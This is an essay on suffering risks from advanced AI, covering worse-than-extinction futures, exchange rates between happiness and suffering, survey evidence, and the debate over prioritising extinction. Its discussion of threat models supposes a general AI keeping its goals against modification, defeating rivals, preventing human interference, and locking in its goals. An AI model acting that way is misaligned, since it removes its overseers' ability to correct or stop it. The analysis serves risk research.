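# Worse-than-death scenarios from advanced AI: why they get little attention, and the Pascal's-mugging problem

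## What worse-than-death scenarios are, and the argument about them

A worse-than-death scenario is a situation so bad that the person or other being living through it would rather permanently stop experiencing anything than have it continue. Cruelty and disease have always caused such situations, but AI researchers study them because a sufficiently capable AI might make suffering last far longer, or affect far more minds, than anything in history has. Most writing on AI catastrophe deals with human extinction. A much smaller literature deals with futures in which people, animals or digital minds survive and suffer. The main institution working on these futures is the Center on Long-Term Risk, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, which states on its *Research* page that its goal is to address worst-case risks from advanced AI. Most of the vocabulary comes from this institute and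 closely related groups, whose members already think the subject deserves more attention.

### Worse than death, worse than extinction

A patient facing surgery usually wants a general anaesthetic because she would rather experience nothing for three hours than feel the operation. But she wants to wake up afterwards, and if the operation would save her life and the hospital had no anaesthetic, she might well go through with it awake. In a worse-than-death scenario, a person would prefer never to experience anything again. The intensity of pain doesn't determine whether someone wants a temporary gap in experience or a permanent end to it, since the patient may be in agony and still want to live. What comes after the pain matters just as much, so the scenarios that worry people most are those in which the pain never ends.

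Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated some conditions, such as depending on a feeding tube, as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor add that the patients made these judgements in advance. People may misjudge what it is like to live with a condition they have only imagined, so the survey supports only the claim that comparing such conditions with death makes sense to people.

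A worse-than-extinction outcome is a future whose overall value is lower than that of a future with no one in it. Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately crude calculus in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a life that never begins as 0. An empty future scores 0. A future with four billion happy lives and six billion unhappy ones scores −2 billion, so it is worse than extinction.

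A world can contain a worse-than-death scenario without being worse than an empty world, and the reverse is also possible. In a world of ten billion flourishing people and one prisoner whose captors torture her for decades, the prisoner is in a worse-than-death scenario, but the world as a whole is far better than an empty one. In another world, every life might contain slightly more misery than happiness, but everyone wants to carry on, out of hope, habit or love for someone. Total welfare there is below zero, yet nobody would choose permanent non-experience. The same could be true of a world of simple minds that suffer but cannot form any preference about their own existence.

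The total depends on the period counted. Sotala and Gloor call it a "net suffering outcome" when unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and a "pan-generational" one when they do so across everyone who will ever live. A bad millennium followed by a million good ones is only the first kind, and a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, could accept it for the sake of what comes later. By that measure, only the pan-generational outcome is worse than extinction over the whole of time.

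### Existential risks and suffering risks

The standard vocabulary for catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Having a car stolen is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. He defines an existential risk, which is global and terminal, as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

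That definition covers more than extinction. Bostrom divided existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life goes on but never develops further), shrieks (an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a small part of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (the things we value slowly disappear). He mentions futures worse than extinction only in a parenthesis, under shrieks. He imagines that a human mind, uploaded to a computer, improves itself, takes over and remakes the world to suit its own preferences, and he remarks that in the worst case such a world would be "worse than worthless". His grid had no column for such futures, and Sotala and Gloor added one, "hellish", to the right of "terminal". They point out that Bostrom had put the same word on a later chart, in 2013, with no example under it.

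David Althaus and Lukas Gloor started from this gap in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They objected that "existential risk" lumps an empty future together with one full of agony, and proposed the separate term "suffering risk", or s-risk, for the risk of an event that causes suffering in cosmically significant amounts. "Significant" here means significant relative to the expected future suffering that we could do something about.

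Their example shows that an s-risk need not be an existential risk. Suppose an event adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. The unhappy beings number roughly a million billion times the people now alive, so this is an s-risk by any ordinary sense of scale. It is not an existential risk, because happy beings still outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one and civilisation has lost only the extra value those 10^25 lives would have had if they had been happy, which is a tiny part of its potential. Conversely, a painless extinction is an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk.

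Whether the future in that example is worse than extinction depends on a person's exchange rate, meaning how many units of happiness she thinks are needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. People who agree on every fact about that future can therefore disagree about whether it is worse than extinction. At a rate of one to one, it is clearly not worse. If all the lives are equally intense, anyone whose rate is above ten billion to one must say that an empty universe would be better. So must anyone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for torture, an intuition that Sotala and Gloor find in several moral traditions.

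Sotala and Gloor use a looser definition of s-risk: severe suffering in amounts far beyond everything that humans and animals on Earth have suffered so far. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a conference talk that introduced the idea to many newcomers, uses almost the same wording. Unlike the 2016 definition, this one doesn't depend on how much suffering one expects in the future. If the expected future already held 10^30 suffering beings, an event that added 10^25 more would raise the total by one part in a hundred thousand. It would hardly count under the 2016 definition but would easily meet the historical one. The historical definition is easier to apply, since nobody knows how much suffering to expect, but it also includes more scenarios. A probability quoted for "an s-risk" therefore means little until one knows which definition the speaker is using.

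Tobias Baumann holds in *A typology of s-risks* (2018) that even factory farming does not count as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

### Three routes to suffering on that scale

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. He offers his examples as informed guesses and warns that s-risks nobody has yet thought of may outweigh all of them together.

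In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of the efficient way to reach some goal, and the agent pursuing that goal either does not care about the suffering or will not sacrifice efficiency to avoid it. Baumann's AI example is a system that runs huge numbers of detailed simulations of minds to learn human psychology or predict what other agents will do. If the simulated minds can suffer, the research causes suffering that nobody wanted.

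An agential s-risk involves an agent that causes harm on purpose, as humans do out of sadism, hatred or revenge. The least obvious AI version is the near miss, in which an AI receives almost the intended values but the error makes it produce what those values were meant to prevent. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal has no reason to seek it. An AI trained to care about suffering already bases its decisions on it, and a single reversed sign would make the AI seek suffering instead of preventing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes a small real case in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model maximise such text instead. The episode was harmless. It shows that a sign error can get into a training run, but it is little evidence of whether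 one would go unnoticed in a system powerful enough to cause serious harm.

Natural s-risks involve suffering that happens without any agent causing it. The standard example is wild animals suffering from hunger, disease and predation across many planets. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that better forecasting, aided by AI, might let a future civilisation intervene without accidentally making things worse. The risk is that such a civilisation could help but would not. Baumann considers natural s-risks generally less worrying than the other two kinds, partly because nobody has found any sign of life beyond Earth.

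### Why AI changes duration and number

Human cruelty has always been limited because victims and torturers die, regimes fall, and only so many people are within reach. Writers on s-risks think advanced AI could loosen each of these limits, and they point to three properties.

One is the stability of goals. An agent that judges its plans by its present goals has a reason to keep them, because a later version with different goals would do worse by its present standards. The Center on Long-Term Risk infers that a general AI with its own goals would make sure that its modified versions and successors kept them, if it had the technical means. A dictator cannot do this with his heirs. The inference applies only to the extent that the AI is an agent with settled final goals, and even such an AI might fail to preserve them.

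If some programs have experiences, the number of minds depends on the supply of computers, because anyone with enough hardware can duplicate a program at little cost. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. Running a digital mind faster could also make it experience more suffering in the same amount of time. Daniel borrows a story from the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded woman by speeding up her time, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. These scenarios assume that digital minds can suffer, which many theories of consciousness allow but philosophers still dispute.

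The remaining property is lock-in, which means the world enters a state that lasts indefinitely. If an AI defeats its rivals and prevents people from interfering with its goals, it may go on treating suffering the same way, with no revolution or change of heart to end it. The Center on Long-Term Risk also uses lock-in to answer the objection that nobody can predict the effects of present actions over millions of years. It argues that if the world might soon settle into one of several lasting states, it is enough to foresee what makes the worse ones more likely, though it could be very hard to tell which states are worse.

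Stable goals, easy copying and lock-in would preserve and multiply a good future just as effectively as a bad one. They increase how good or how bad the future could be, and whether preventing the bad outcome deserves priority depends on probabilities and values.

### Expected value, and the argument in four steps

The usual tool for weighing stakes against chances is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the future has a 90 per cent chance of going well, worth +100, a 9.9 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 0.1 per cent chance of something hellish, worth −50,000. The expected value is 90 + 0 − 50, or +40. If the hellish chance doubles to 0.2 per cent and the chance of extinction falls to 9.8 per cent, the expected value becomes 90 + 0 − 100, or −10. A shift of 0.1 percentage points has made the future worse than extinction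 in expectation. This change is due almost entirely to the size of the −50,000 figure, which is a disutility, a number for how bad an outcome is on the scale used to compare choices.

In July 2018 a compact version of the argument for putting worse-than-death scenarios first appeared on an online forum about rationality and AI risk. It comes down to four steps:

1. Worse-than-death scenarios are possible, including some that last indefinitely.
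2. People neglect them, because they are unpleasant to think about and because they are very unlikely compared with other outcomes.
3. Their extreme disutility balances their low probability.
4. So preventing them comes first.

The forum version went further and held that one should do anything to prevent them. The four steps are contentious enough without that.

The first step is easy to grant, since a great many things are possible. The proposed scenarios included an AI built to maximise suffering, an AI that adopts humanity's religious ideas of hell along with its other values, and hostile aliens. The second step conflates two explanations for the neglect, unpleasantness and low probability. Unpleasantness is a bad reason for ignoring a danger, but low probability can be an excellent one, and people are right to ignore most unlikely things. Whether the neglect is a mistake therefore depends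 on the third step.

The third step is an assertion, because the argument includes no probability or disutility with which to check that one "balances" the other. In the sum above, a hellish outcome with one chance in a thousand took 50 points off the total. At one chance in a million, the same outcome takes off a twentieth of a point. To restore the balance, its disutility would have to be a thousand times larger. Somebody would have to justify that increase, since anyone can offset a lower probability by writing down a bigger number.

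Daniel, who wants more work on s-risks, also warns against concluding that preventing them is the best thing to do just because they are the worst risks. That reasoning leaves out how likely they are, whether anyone can reduce them, and how many people are already trying. He points out that trying to prevent s-risks would make no sense if nothing could be done about them, however terrible they were.

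Writers have responded to the argument in three ways. Some think its conclusion is roughly right and that better premises can support it, so neglecting these outcomes is a mistake. Others accept that the outcomes would be terrible but think it is right to prioritise preventing extinction. Sceptics reject the form of the reasoning as a Pascal's mugging, in which a very improbable claim determines a choice only because the claimed stakes are enormous.

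## The view that these outcomes are wrongly neglected

People who think the neglect is a mistake do not have to claim that extreme disutility "balances" a low probability. Althaus and Gloor begin from the more modest point that survival "does not always imply utopian outcomes", so anyone trying to secure a future for humanity should also care what that future contains. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, which draws on Baumann and Gloor, builds the case for working on s-risks from three premises:

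1. We should focus on the long-term future, because most of the beings who matter will live then and we can predictably do them some good.
2. Reducing intense suffering is a fundamental moral responsibility and belongs among the top priorities for that future.
3. The most effective way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes.

Someone can accept all three and still expect the future to go well, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down.

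### Influencing the distant future

The first premise, which philosophers call longtermism, is partly moral: future beings count and will probably far outnumber those alive now. It also includes a practical claim, that people today can predictably influence the far future. This is harder to defend, because the chance of an s-risk may depend on things that nobody alive can foresee. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. For example, someone who campaigns for kinder treatment of animals may hope that the effect will grow over the centuries, but an unpredictable event could stop or reverse it.

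The Center mainly answers with the lock-in argument already described, which requires us to foresee only what pushes the world towards a worse lasting state. The Center also suggests leaving some of the work to later generations, who will know more about the dangers they face, and starting now to spread norms against actions that risk immense suffering.

Both answers reduce the problem but don't remove it. If civilisation would drift into the same bad state anyway, preventing an early lock-in only delays it. Extinction is also a lasting state, and the easiest one to recognise. The first premise therefore gives at least as much reason to prevent extinction as to prevent s-risks, and putting s-risks first requires a further argument.

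### The exchange rate

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying tickets in a lottery of possible futures. A tiny share of the tickets lead to utopia, others bring a great deal of happiness along with some serious suffering, and the bad ones bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether another ticket is worth having depends on a forecast of the expected amount of happiness for each unit of suffering in the future, and on a value judgement about how much happiness is needed to outweigh a unit of suffering. By their test, preventing extinction is good only if the expected amount is greater than the amount needed.

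Let H be the expected happiness in the future, S the expected suffering, and r a person's exchange rate, meaning the units of happiness they think it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. That person values the future at H − rS, which is above zero exactly when H/S is greater than r. Suppose two people agree about every fact, including that H is 100 and S is 1. The first has a rate of 10 and values this future at 100 − 10 = +90, so she wants humanity to survive. The second has a rate of 1,000 and values it at 100 − 1,000 = −900, so by his values, making that future more likely does harm.

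A positive result doesn't settle what the woman should work on. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Raising that chance by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 to her. Cutting the suffering in the surviving future by a tenth is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. If the cut in suffering is even slightly easier to achieve, she should work on that, although she is glad that others are preventing extinction. To the man, the cut in suffering is worth 90 and the extra point of survival is worth −9. Even so, Althaus and Gloor want people like him to cooperate with those working to prevent extinction, rather than oppose them, and to concentrate on making the future better.

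The expected ratio can also differ greatly from the ratio in a typical future. Suppose 99 futures out of 100 contain one unit of happiness and one of suffering, while the hundredth contains 9,901 units of happiness and one of suffering. The expected ratio is 100 to 1, so the woman with a rate of 10 still favours survival, although by her own values 99 of the 100 futures are worse than nothing. Althaus and Gloor suspect that most of the expected happiness in the real future likewise comes from a few unlikely scenarios.

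Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, privately put the expected ratio at a million to one. At that ratio, even the man with a rate of 1,000 would favour preventing extinction. Althaus and Gloor think the figure is far too high because it leaves almost no room for dangers nobody has thought of. But they accept that the ratio is above one to one, plausibly by quite a bit. So by their own forecast, anyone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would favour preventing extinction.

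Althaus, in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units. He imagines a woman, Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour. The amount of happiness she needs to outweigh suffering looks enormous or tiny depending on the question, so a rate such as "1,000 to 1" means little unless we know which suffering and which happiness it compares. Althaus suggests comparing people's answers to the same questions instead. For example, people could be asked for the smallest X at which they would create a world where 100 people suffer extremely and X people live in a utopia. Each person's answer gives a rough idea of their rate, and their answers to many such questions would show whether they give suffering more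 weight than other people do.

### Moral views that raise the rate

Some moral views give suffering extra weight. A person who holds one will accept more suffering only if it comes with much more good, perhaps 10 or 10,000 times as much.

On other views, happiness counts for less. According to the asymmetry about creating lives, creating someone whose life has more suffering than happiness is bad, but creating someone with a happy life is at best neutral. People who hold this view may weigh happiness and suffering equally in people who already exist. But when they judge a future made up of people who don't exist yet, happy lives add nothing to H, while miserable ones still add to S. Some philosophers have concluded that the asymmetry should lead us to favour extinction, though others dispute this.

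On a related view, each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, while each extra miserable life is just as bad as the first. The difference grows with the population. If, for illustration, the value of happy lives rises with the square root of their number, the 10^35 happy beings in the earlier future count for about 3 × 10^17, and the 10^25 unhappy ones outweigh them by a factor of roughly thirty million. A future that looked overwhelmingly good is then far worse than an empty one, even though no single life's suffering has been given extra weight.

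The strongest views hold that no finite amount of happiness can offset some kinds of suffering. A defence of this position posted on an online forum in 2025 begins by arguing that a utilitarian can consistently accept it. She can believe that only consequences matter, that welfare is all that counts in them, that everyone's welfare counts equally and that we should make the total as good as possible, without believing that enough happiness can offset any suffering, however severe. To reach that further conclusion, she must also assume that all welfare sits on a single number line. She could instead describe each world with two numbers, one for catastrophic suffering and one for everything else, rank worlds by the first and use the second only to break ties. She could still add and compare welfare, but no finite amount of ordinary happiness would make up for one more case of catastrophic suffering.

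The best-known theorem about rational choice under risk, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, doesn't refute her view, because it assumes continuity, which she rejects when the terrible outcome is catastrophic suffering. Continuity means that for any good, middling and terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible one is exactly as good as getting the middling one for certain.

Consistency doesn't make the view true, so the essay adds a thought experiment. A perfectly rational being that cares only about its own pleasure and pain will live through the life of everyone in the world. Would it accept seventy years of the worst conceivable torture in return for any amount of bliss afterwards? The author would refuse. He suggests that the bliss needed to compensate for suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches some threshold, so the amount is astronomically large before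 it becomes infinite.

Commenters objected to the idea of a threshold beyond which no amount of happiness can offset suffering. It implies that if the worst suffering that happiness can still offset became very slightly worse, no improvement to the rest of the world, however vast, could justify the change. One commenter added that a person choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would first have to work out which flavour carried the smaller risk of extreme suffering. The author replied that he had moved partway towards thinking his substantive claim was wrong. He also accepts that any reduction in the chance of such suffering takes priority, however tiny the chance, which is very close to what sceptics call a Pascal's mugging. If a trillion units of happiness could offset one unit of extreme suffering, almost the same priorities would follow without a threshold to defend.

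### The classical utilitarian reply

Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that works on s-risks, points out that many people are horrified by the suffering on Earth, while few seem horrified by the lack of happiness on Mars. A classical utilitarian can answer that this shows how hard it is to sympathise with people who never exist, and that if we want to help others for their own sakes, it is odd to ignore everyone who would have been glad to live. Bentham's Bulldog (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, also doubts that common intuitions support the asymmetry. Most people think we have no duty to create happy people, but it is plausible that we have some reason to, which the asymmetry denies.

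She can also point out that people drive for pleasure and go through the pain of childbirth, which suggests they are willing to accept some severe suffering, or some risk of it, for other goods. The worst pain may seem worse than the best pleasure is good because it is more intense. Natural selection would favor making injury hurt more than any single pleasure feels good, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a second and can't gain one that fast. The worst pains might then contain more units, with each unit counting the same as a unit of pleasure. Minds designed from scratch need not share this imbalance.

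People with high rates reply that a comfortable person can't properly imagine agony when she accepts the risk of it, and that accepting a risk for oneself is different from imposing it on someone else. I don't think either side can settle this by appealing to ordinary choices, which almost never involve suffering this bad.

### How people trade happiness against suffering

Psychologists have begun to ask people outside philosophy how much happiness would outweigh extreme suffering. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some participants read that part of the population always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, these participants said that 76 per cent of the people would have to be happy for the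 world to be better than nothing, or about three happy people for each suffering one. The others read that everyone spent part of their life in each state, and they wanted happiness for an average of 75 per cent of the time.

Another 356 people answered a similar question using a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild states at −1 and +1. The last column below shows what a one-to-one count would require if "mild" means one point on that scale.

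| People in the imagined world | Average share of happy people required | Share a one-to-one count requires |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy and extremely unhappy | 72% | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy and extremely unhappy | 82% | just over 99% |
| Extremely happy and mildly unhappy | 62% | about 1% |
| Mildly happy and mildly unhappy | 65% | just over 50% |

In the second row, the average participant judged that 82 people in a mildly pleasant state would outweigh 18 in the worst agony imaginable. A classical utilitarian would consider that world a disaster. In the third row, participants gave suffering far more weight than a classical utilitarian would. They did distinguish between mild and extreme states, but their answers changed so little that it is hard to infer a stable exchange rate between happiness and suffering from them.

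To separate intensity from moral weight, Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average requirement for happiness fell to 62 per cent of people, or 60 per cent of the time, which is about one and a half units of happiness for each unit of suffering. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered either 50 or 51. A large minority were therefore close to the classical utilitarian view, and participants who required more happiness pulled the average up.

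The asymmetry disappeared when the question was about adding one person. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, 157 participants rated adding an extremely happy person to a world of a million neutral people at 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person at 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint. A follow-up with 369 people found the same balance for an empty world and for one with ten billion people. Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, likewise reports that many participants in his surveys counted a child's prospect of a good life as a reason to create that child.

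The philosopher William MacAskill cited the result about adding a person as evidence that people judge happy and unhappy lives symmetrically. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that he left out the experiments in which people wanted more happiness than suffering. Both descriptions of the data are accurate. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a change to a world differently from the world as a whole, so they can approve of adding each happy person and still want a large majority of people to be happy.

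Wording may explain some of the gap too. David Reinstein, who organised two expert reviews of the study for The Unjournal, reports that one reviewer, the economist Stijn Bruers, suggested also asking what share of unhappy people would make a world negative overall. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally but wants a clear margin before committing herself might say 75 per cent happy for "positive" and 75 per cent unhappy for "negative". The study asked only for the first figure, which would make her look averse to suffering. The other reviewer objected that an average of very different moral positions may not be anyone's actual view. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

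In the team's own pilots, answers varied widely with the wording. When they asked how many times more happy people than unhappy people a world needed, the median was 8.5, compared with 3 or 4 with their usual wording. In a pilot that asked 172 people whether they would push a button to create a new world, participants wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites that figure and a survey by Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks. He asked 99 people how many extra happy years they would want in return for one minute of extreme suffering, and about 45 per cent said no number would be enough.

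The Center for Reducing Suffering relies most on an experiment in which 789 people compared civilisations of different sizes. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center infers that most people would rather prevent a vast miserable population than create a vast happy one, and that democratic governments should take note. The inference is reasonable if the two outcomes are equally likely, but participants never had to choose between a small chance of preventing misery and a larger chance of preventing extinction. Some also worried about overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out. In other experiments, participants even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised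 average welfare, which is a reason for caution in basing policy on such answers.

At the usual rates of 1.5 to 3, preventing extinction is good by Althaus and Gloor's test unless the expected ratio is very low. Based on the button pilot, the threshold would be 100 to 1. Only the people who refused every trade would reject survival whatever the ratio, but they were judging a minute of their own agony and might judge a civilisation differently.

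### Acting under moral uncertainty

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right might still prioritize preventing s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that nearly every moral view counts severe suffering as bad, while views differ widely on what makes a future good. Althaus similarly guesses that far more possible futures would strike almost everyone as terrible than as wonderful. So preventing the terrible ones might be a sound choice even for people who doubt that suffering deserves special weight.

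Even if we agree that something is bad, we still have to decide how much to give up to prevent it. Suppose a woman puts 90 per cent credence in an exchange rate of 1 unit of happiness per unit of suffering and 10 per cent in a rate of 1,000, and expects the future to contain 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. She could average the future's value on the two views, weighted by her credence in each. If a unit of happiness has the same value on both views, the average is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × (−900) = −0.9, which makes survival slightly bad. If a unit of suffering has the same value on both, the future is worth 99 on the first view and −0.9 on the second, and the average is about +89, which makes survival very good. Neither moral view determines which unit she should hold fixed.

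Althaus and Gloor prefer a moral parliament, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems and the delegates bargain. This avoids the problem of units. But if a tenth of the delegates care mainly about suffering, they can expect roughly a tenth of the influence. That supports giving s-risks a share of the resources, though it doesn't by itself justify putting them first.

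Moral uncertainty can also favour preventing extinction, because survivors can keep thinking about ethics and change course. The Center replies that people in futures with s-risks have often lost the control they would need to change course, since powerful AIs may have taken over or civilisation may have spread too far for anyone to coordinate. This reply weakens the case for putting extinction first, but only for s-risks that involve such a loss of control. Althaus and Gloor accept that even people who care strongly about suffering should welcome some effort to keep humanity's options open.

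### Why concentrate on the worst outcomes

The third premise is meant to show why someone who puts reducing suffering first should work on preventing the worst futures rather than on depression or factory farming. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that this premise depends on two claims. The first is that much of the expected suffering comes from a fairly small set of causes that we can influence. If future suffering instead has many unrelated causes, as mental illness does, there may be no single event to prevent. The second is that moving from the worst futures to a typical one would prevent many times more suffering than moving from a typical future to one with none.

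Suppose a typical future contains 100 units of suffering and the worst one contains a million, with one chance in a thousand of happening. Halving that chance prevents 500 units in expectation, while removing all suffering from the typical future prevents 100. If the worst future has only one chance in 100,000, halving it prevents 5 units, and removing the typical future's suffering prevents twenty times as much. The third premise therefore holds only if the worst outcomes are not too unlikely. The Center acknowledges this, and the argument that many separate routes lead to such outcomes, which a later section examines, is meant to show that they are likely enough.

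The Center gives two reasons to think the worst futures would be much worse than typical ones. The first is that a civilisation spread across space could produce far more suffering than exists today. The second is that familiar suffering may shrink without our help, since health and life satisfaction have been rising and people have extended moral concern to more and more beings. The second reason is weaker, because over the same period people built factory farms, and by 2020 the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year. Technology improved most human lives but made a great many animal lives worse, so it is hard to be confident that later generations will reduce ordinary suffering by default.

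### Is avoiding the worst easier than reaching the best?

Althaus and Gloor say that creating a vast amount of happiness without causing vast suffering "requires hitting a bulls-eye in the space of all possible outcomes". Many things have to go right at once, and people disagree about what to aim for. To avoid the worst futures, we only have to stay out of one region of that space. They add that few people work on s-risks, so the best opportunities to reduce them are less likely to have been taken.

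The comparison is fair if the alternative is building a utopia. But people who work on extinction are also trying to avoid a bad outcome, so the bull's-eye argument gives no reason to work on s-risks instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a more specific argument for focusing on s-risks. Many researchers think AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend, is both central to preventing extinction and extremely hard to solve completely. Preventing s-risks from AI might require only part of the solution, such as steering a system away from vengeful preferences or making two powerful systems less likely to fall into destructive conflict. These smaller problems are worth special effort only if they can be solved and wouldn't be solved anyway in the course of other work.

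An easier problem can still be a worse use of time if the risk is small to begin with. Halving a one-in-a-thousand risk of a hellish future lowers its probability by 0.05 percentage points, while cutting a 10 per cent risk of extinction by a hundredth lowers its probability by 0.1 points. The work on the hellish future then does more good only if preventing that future is worth more than twice as much as preventing extinction, given what would happen instead in each case. People with high exchange rates will think it easily is. For others, the answer depends on how much they think a good future is worth.

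It can also be hard to tell whether a project helps. Work on alignment might prevent an indifferent AI from running simulations full of suffering minds. But the Center doubts that it is a robust way to reduce s-risks, because it could also make a near miss more likely or give a cruel dictator an AI that reliably obeys him. The Center has more confidence in research on cooperation between AI systems, which it funds and carries out itself. That research might work whatever goals the systems have, because a war between them would usually leave all of them worse off. Reducing political polarisation might help too, but many people already work on that for other reasons, so an extra volunteer there may add less than one would expect from the small number of self-described s-risk researchers.

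## The view that extinction rightly comes first

Someone can accept that a hellish future would be worse than an empty one and still work on preventing extinction, because extinction seems much more likely and easier to do something about. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, takes roughly this position in its profile *S-risks*. It guesses that an outcome worse than extinction is very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction, and gives this as one reason it focuses on extinction. It also knows of fewer good opportunities to work on s-risks than on its top priorities.

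80,000 Hours suggests two reasons why the risk might be low. Future people may have strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, and agents generally seem to pursue happiness and avoid suffering. Both make it unlikely that many people will choose a hellish future. They apply less to suffering that arises as a by-product, for which 80,000 Hours cites factory farming as a precedent. Its guess about the risk is weak evidence, because it gives no number and says the risk is hard to know when so few people study the subject. The guess also covers only outcomes worse than extinction, and some s-risks are not that bad.

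### Is survival good on average?

Putting extinction first makes sense only if humanity's survival is worth having. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that it probably is (*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*).

They first extrapolate from the present, which gives no firm answer. Most people seem glad to be alive, but most farmed animals probably have miserable lives, and most small wild animals may too. In their mathematical model, spreading this mixture across space is good if each animal's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, and bad if it is weighted by the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a human under the first rule but a hundredth under the second, so vast numbers of small animals can outweigh the people.

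Brauner and Grosse-Holz also offer a more abstract and more hopeful argument. Future agents, human or artificial, will probably have the technology to shape the world as they like, so a great deal depends on their preferences. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare those preferences with the ones we would hold after long reflection. Agents who also reflect will tend to agree with us, and those who don't will probably care about something unrelated, because very few possible preferences are the exact opposite of ours. We should therefore expect future agents to put far more resources into creating happy minds than tormented ones.

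The main danger is that minds created as tools by indifferent agents might suffer incidentally, since nobody knows whether such minds would be happy by default. On balance, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settling space has positive expected value on most, but not an overwhelming majority, of the views that judge a future by the welfare in it.

A critic on an online forum accepts that few agents will aim at suffering but doubts that this makes the future good. Many people think that a good life needs several things, such as freedom, friendship and contact with reality, and that intense pain alone is enough to make a life terrible. If so, agents indifferent to both could easily create what is bad but would seldom create what is good. This objection applies even to people who give suffering no extra weight.

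The critic also supposes a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths. The expected result is one extra Earth's worth of wild animals, enough to cancel the benefit of ending all wild-animal suffering on this one. But the probability is only an assumption, and the conclusion depends entirely on multiplying it by an enormous number.

### What happens if humanity dies out

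If humans went extinct, another species could evolve to build a civilisation, or aliens could settle the regions that humans would have reached. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that people who are pessimistic about humanity should take this possibility seriously, because those civilisations would probably share even fewer of our values.

The critic turns this into a test, in which a pessimist values human settlement of space at −1. If humanity dies out, there is a chance p that others settle space instead, and their settlement would be x times as bad as ours. Extinction then has an expected value of −px, so the pessimist should prefer survival only if px is greater than 1. If p is 25 per cent, the other settlers must be more than four times as bad as we would be. The critic sees no solid evidence that they would be, since we have only our own species to judge from.

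Extinction caused by AI is a special case because the AI that killed everyone would probably spread through space itself. That puts p close to 1, so human survival is preferable if the AI would be even slightly worse than humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think that preventing such an extinction is probably good even on a strongly pessimistic view. The critic tentatively guesses that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would, which would reverse the conclusion.

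Brauner and Grosse-Holz use their most confident phrase, "robustly positive", only for work to prevent extinction from causes other than AI. Work on pandemics and nuclear war also prevents smaller catastrophes, after which the survivors might rebuild with worse values or race recklessly to develop AI. They estimate that this side benefit is worth about half as much as preventing extinction. They think alignment work brings less of this benefit because a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a catastrophe from which people recover.

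Pilz, Bergman and colleagues later wrote a second critique as an exercise, committing to attack the thesis before doing most of their research. One of them still concluded that preventing extinction was good. That member thought that the extreme futures determine the expected value, and that a powerful AI that deliberately creates what is good is much easier to imagine than one that deliberately creates what is bad.

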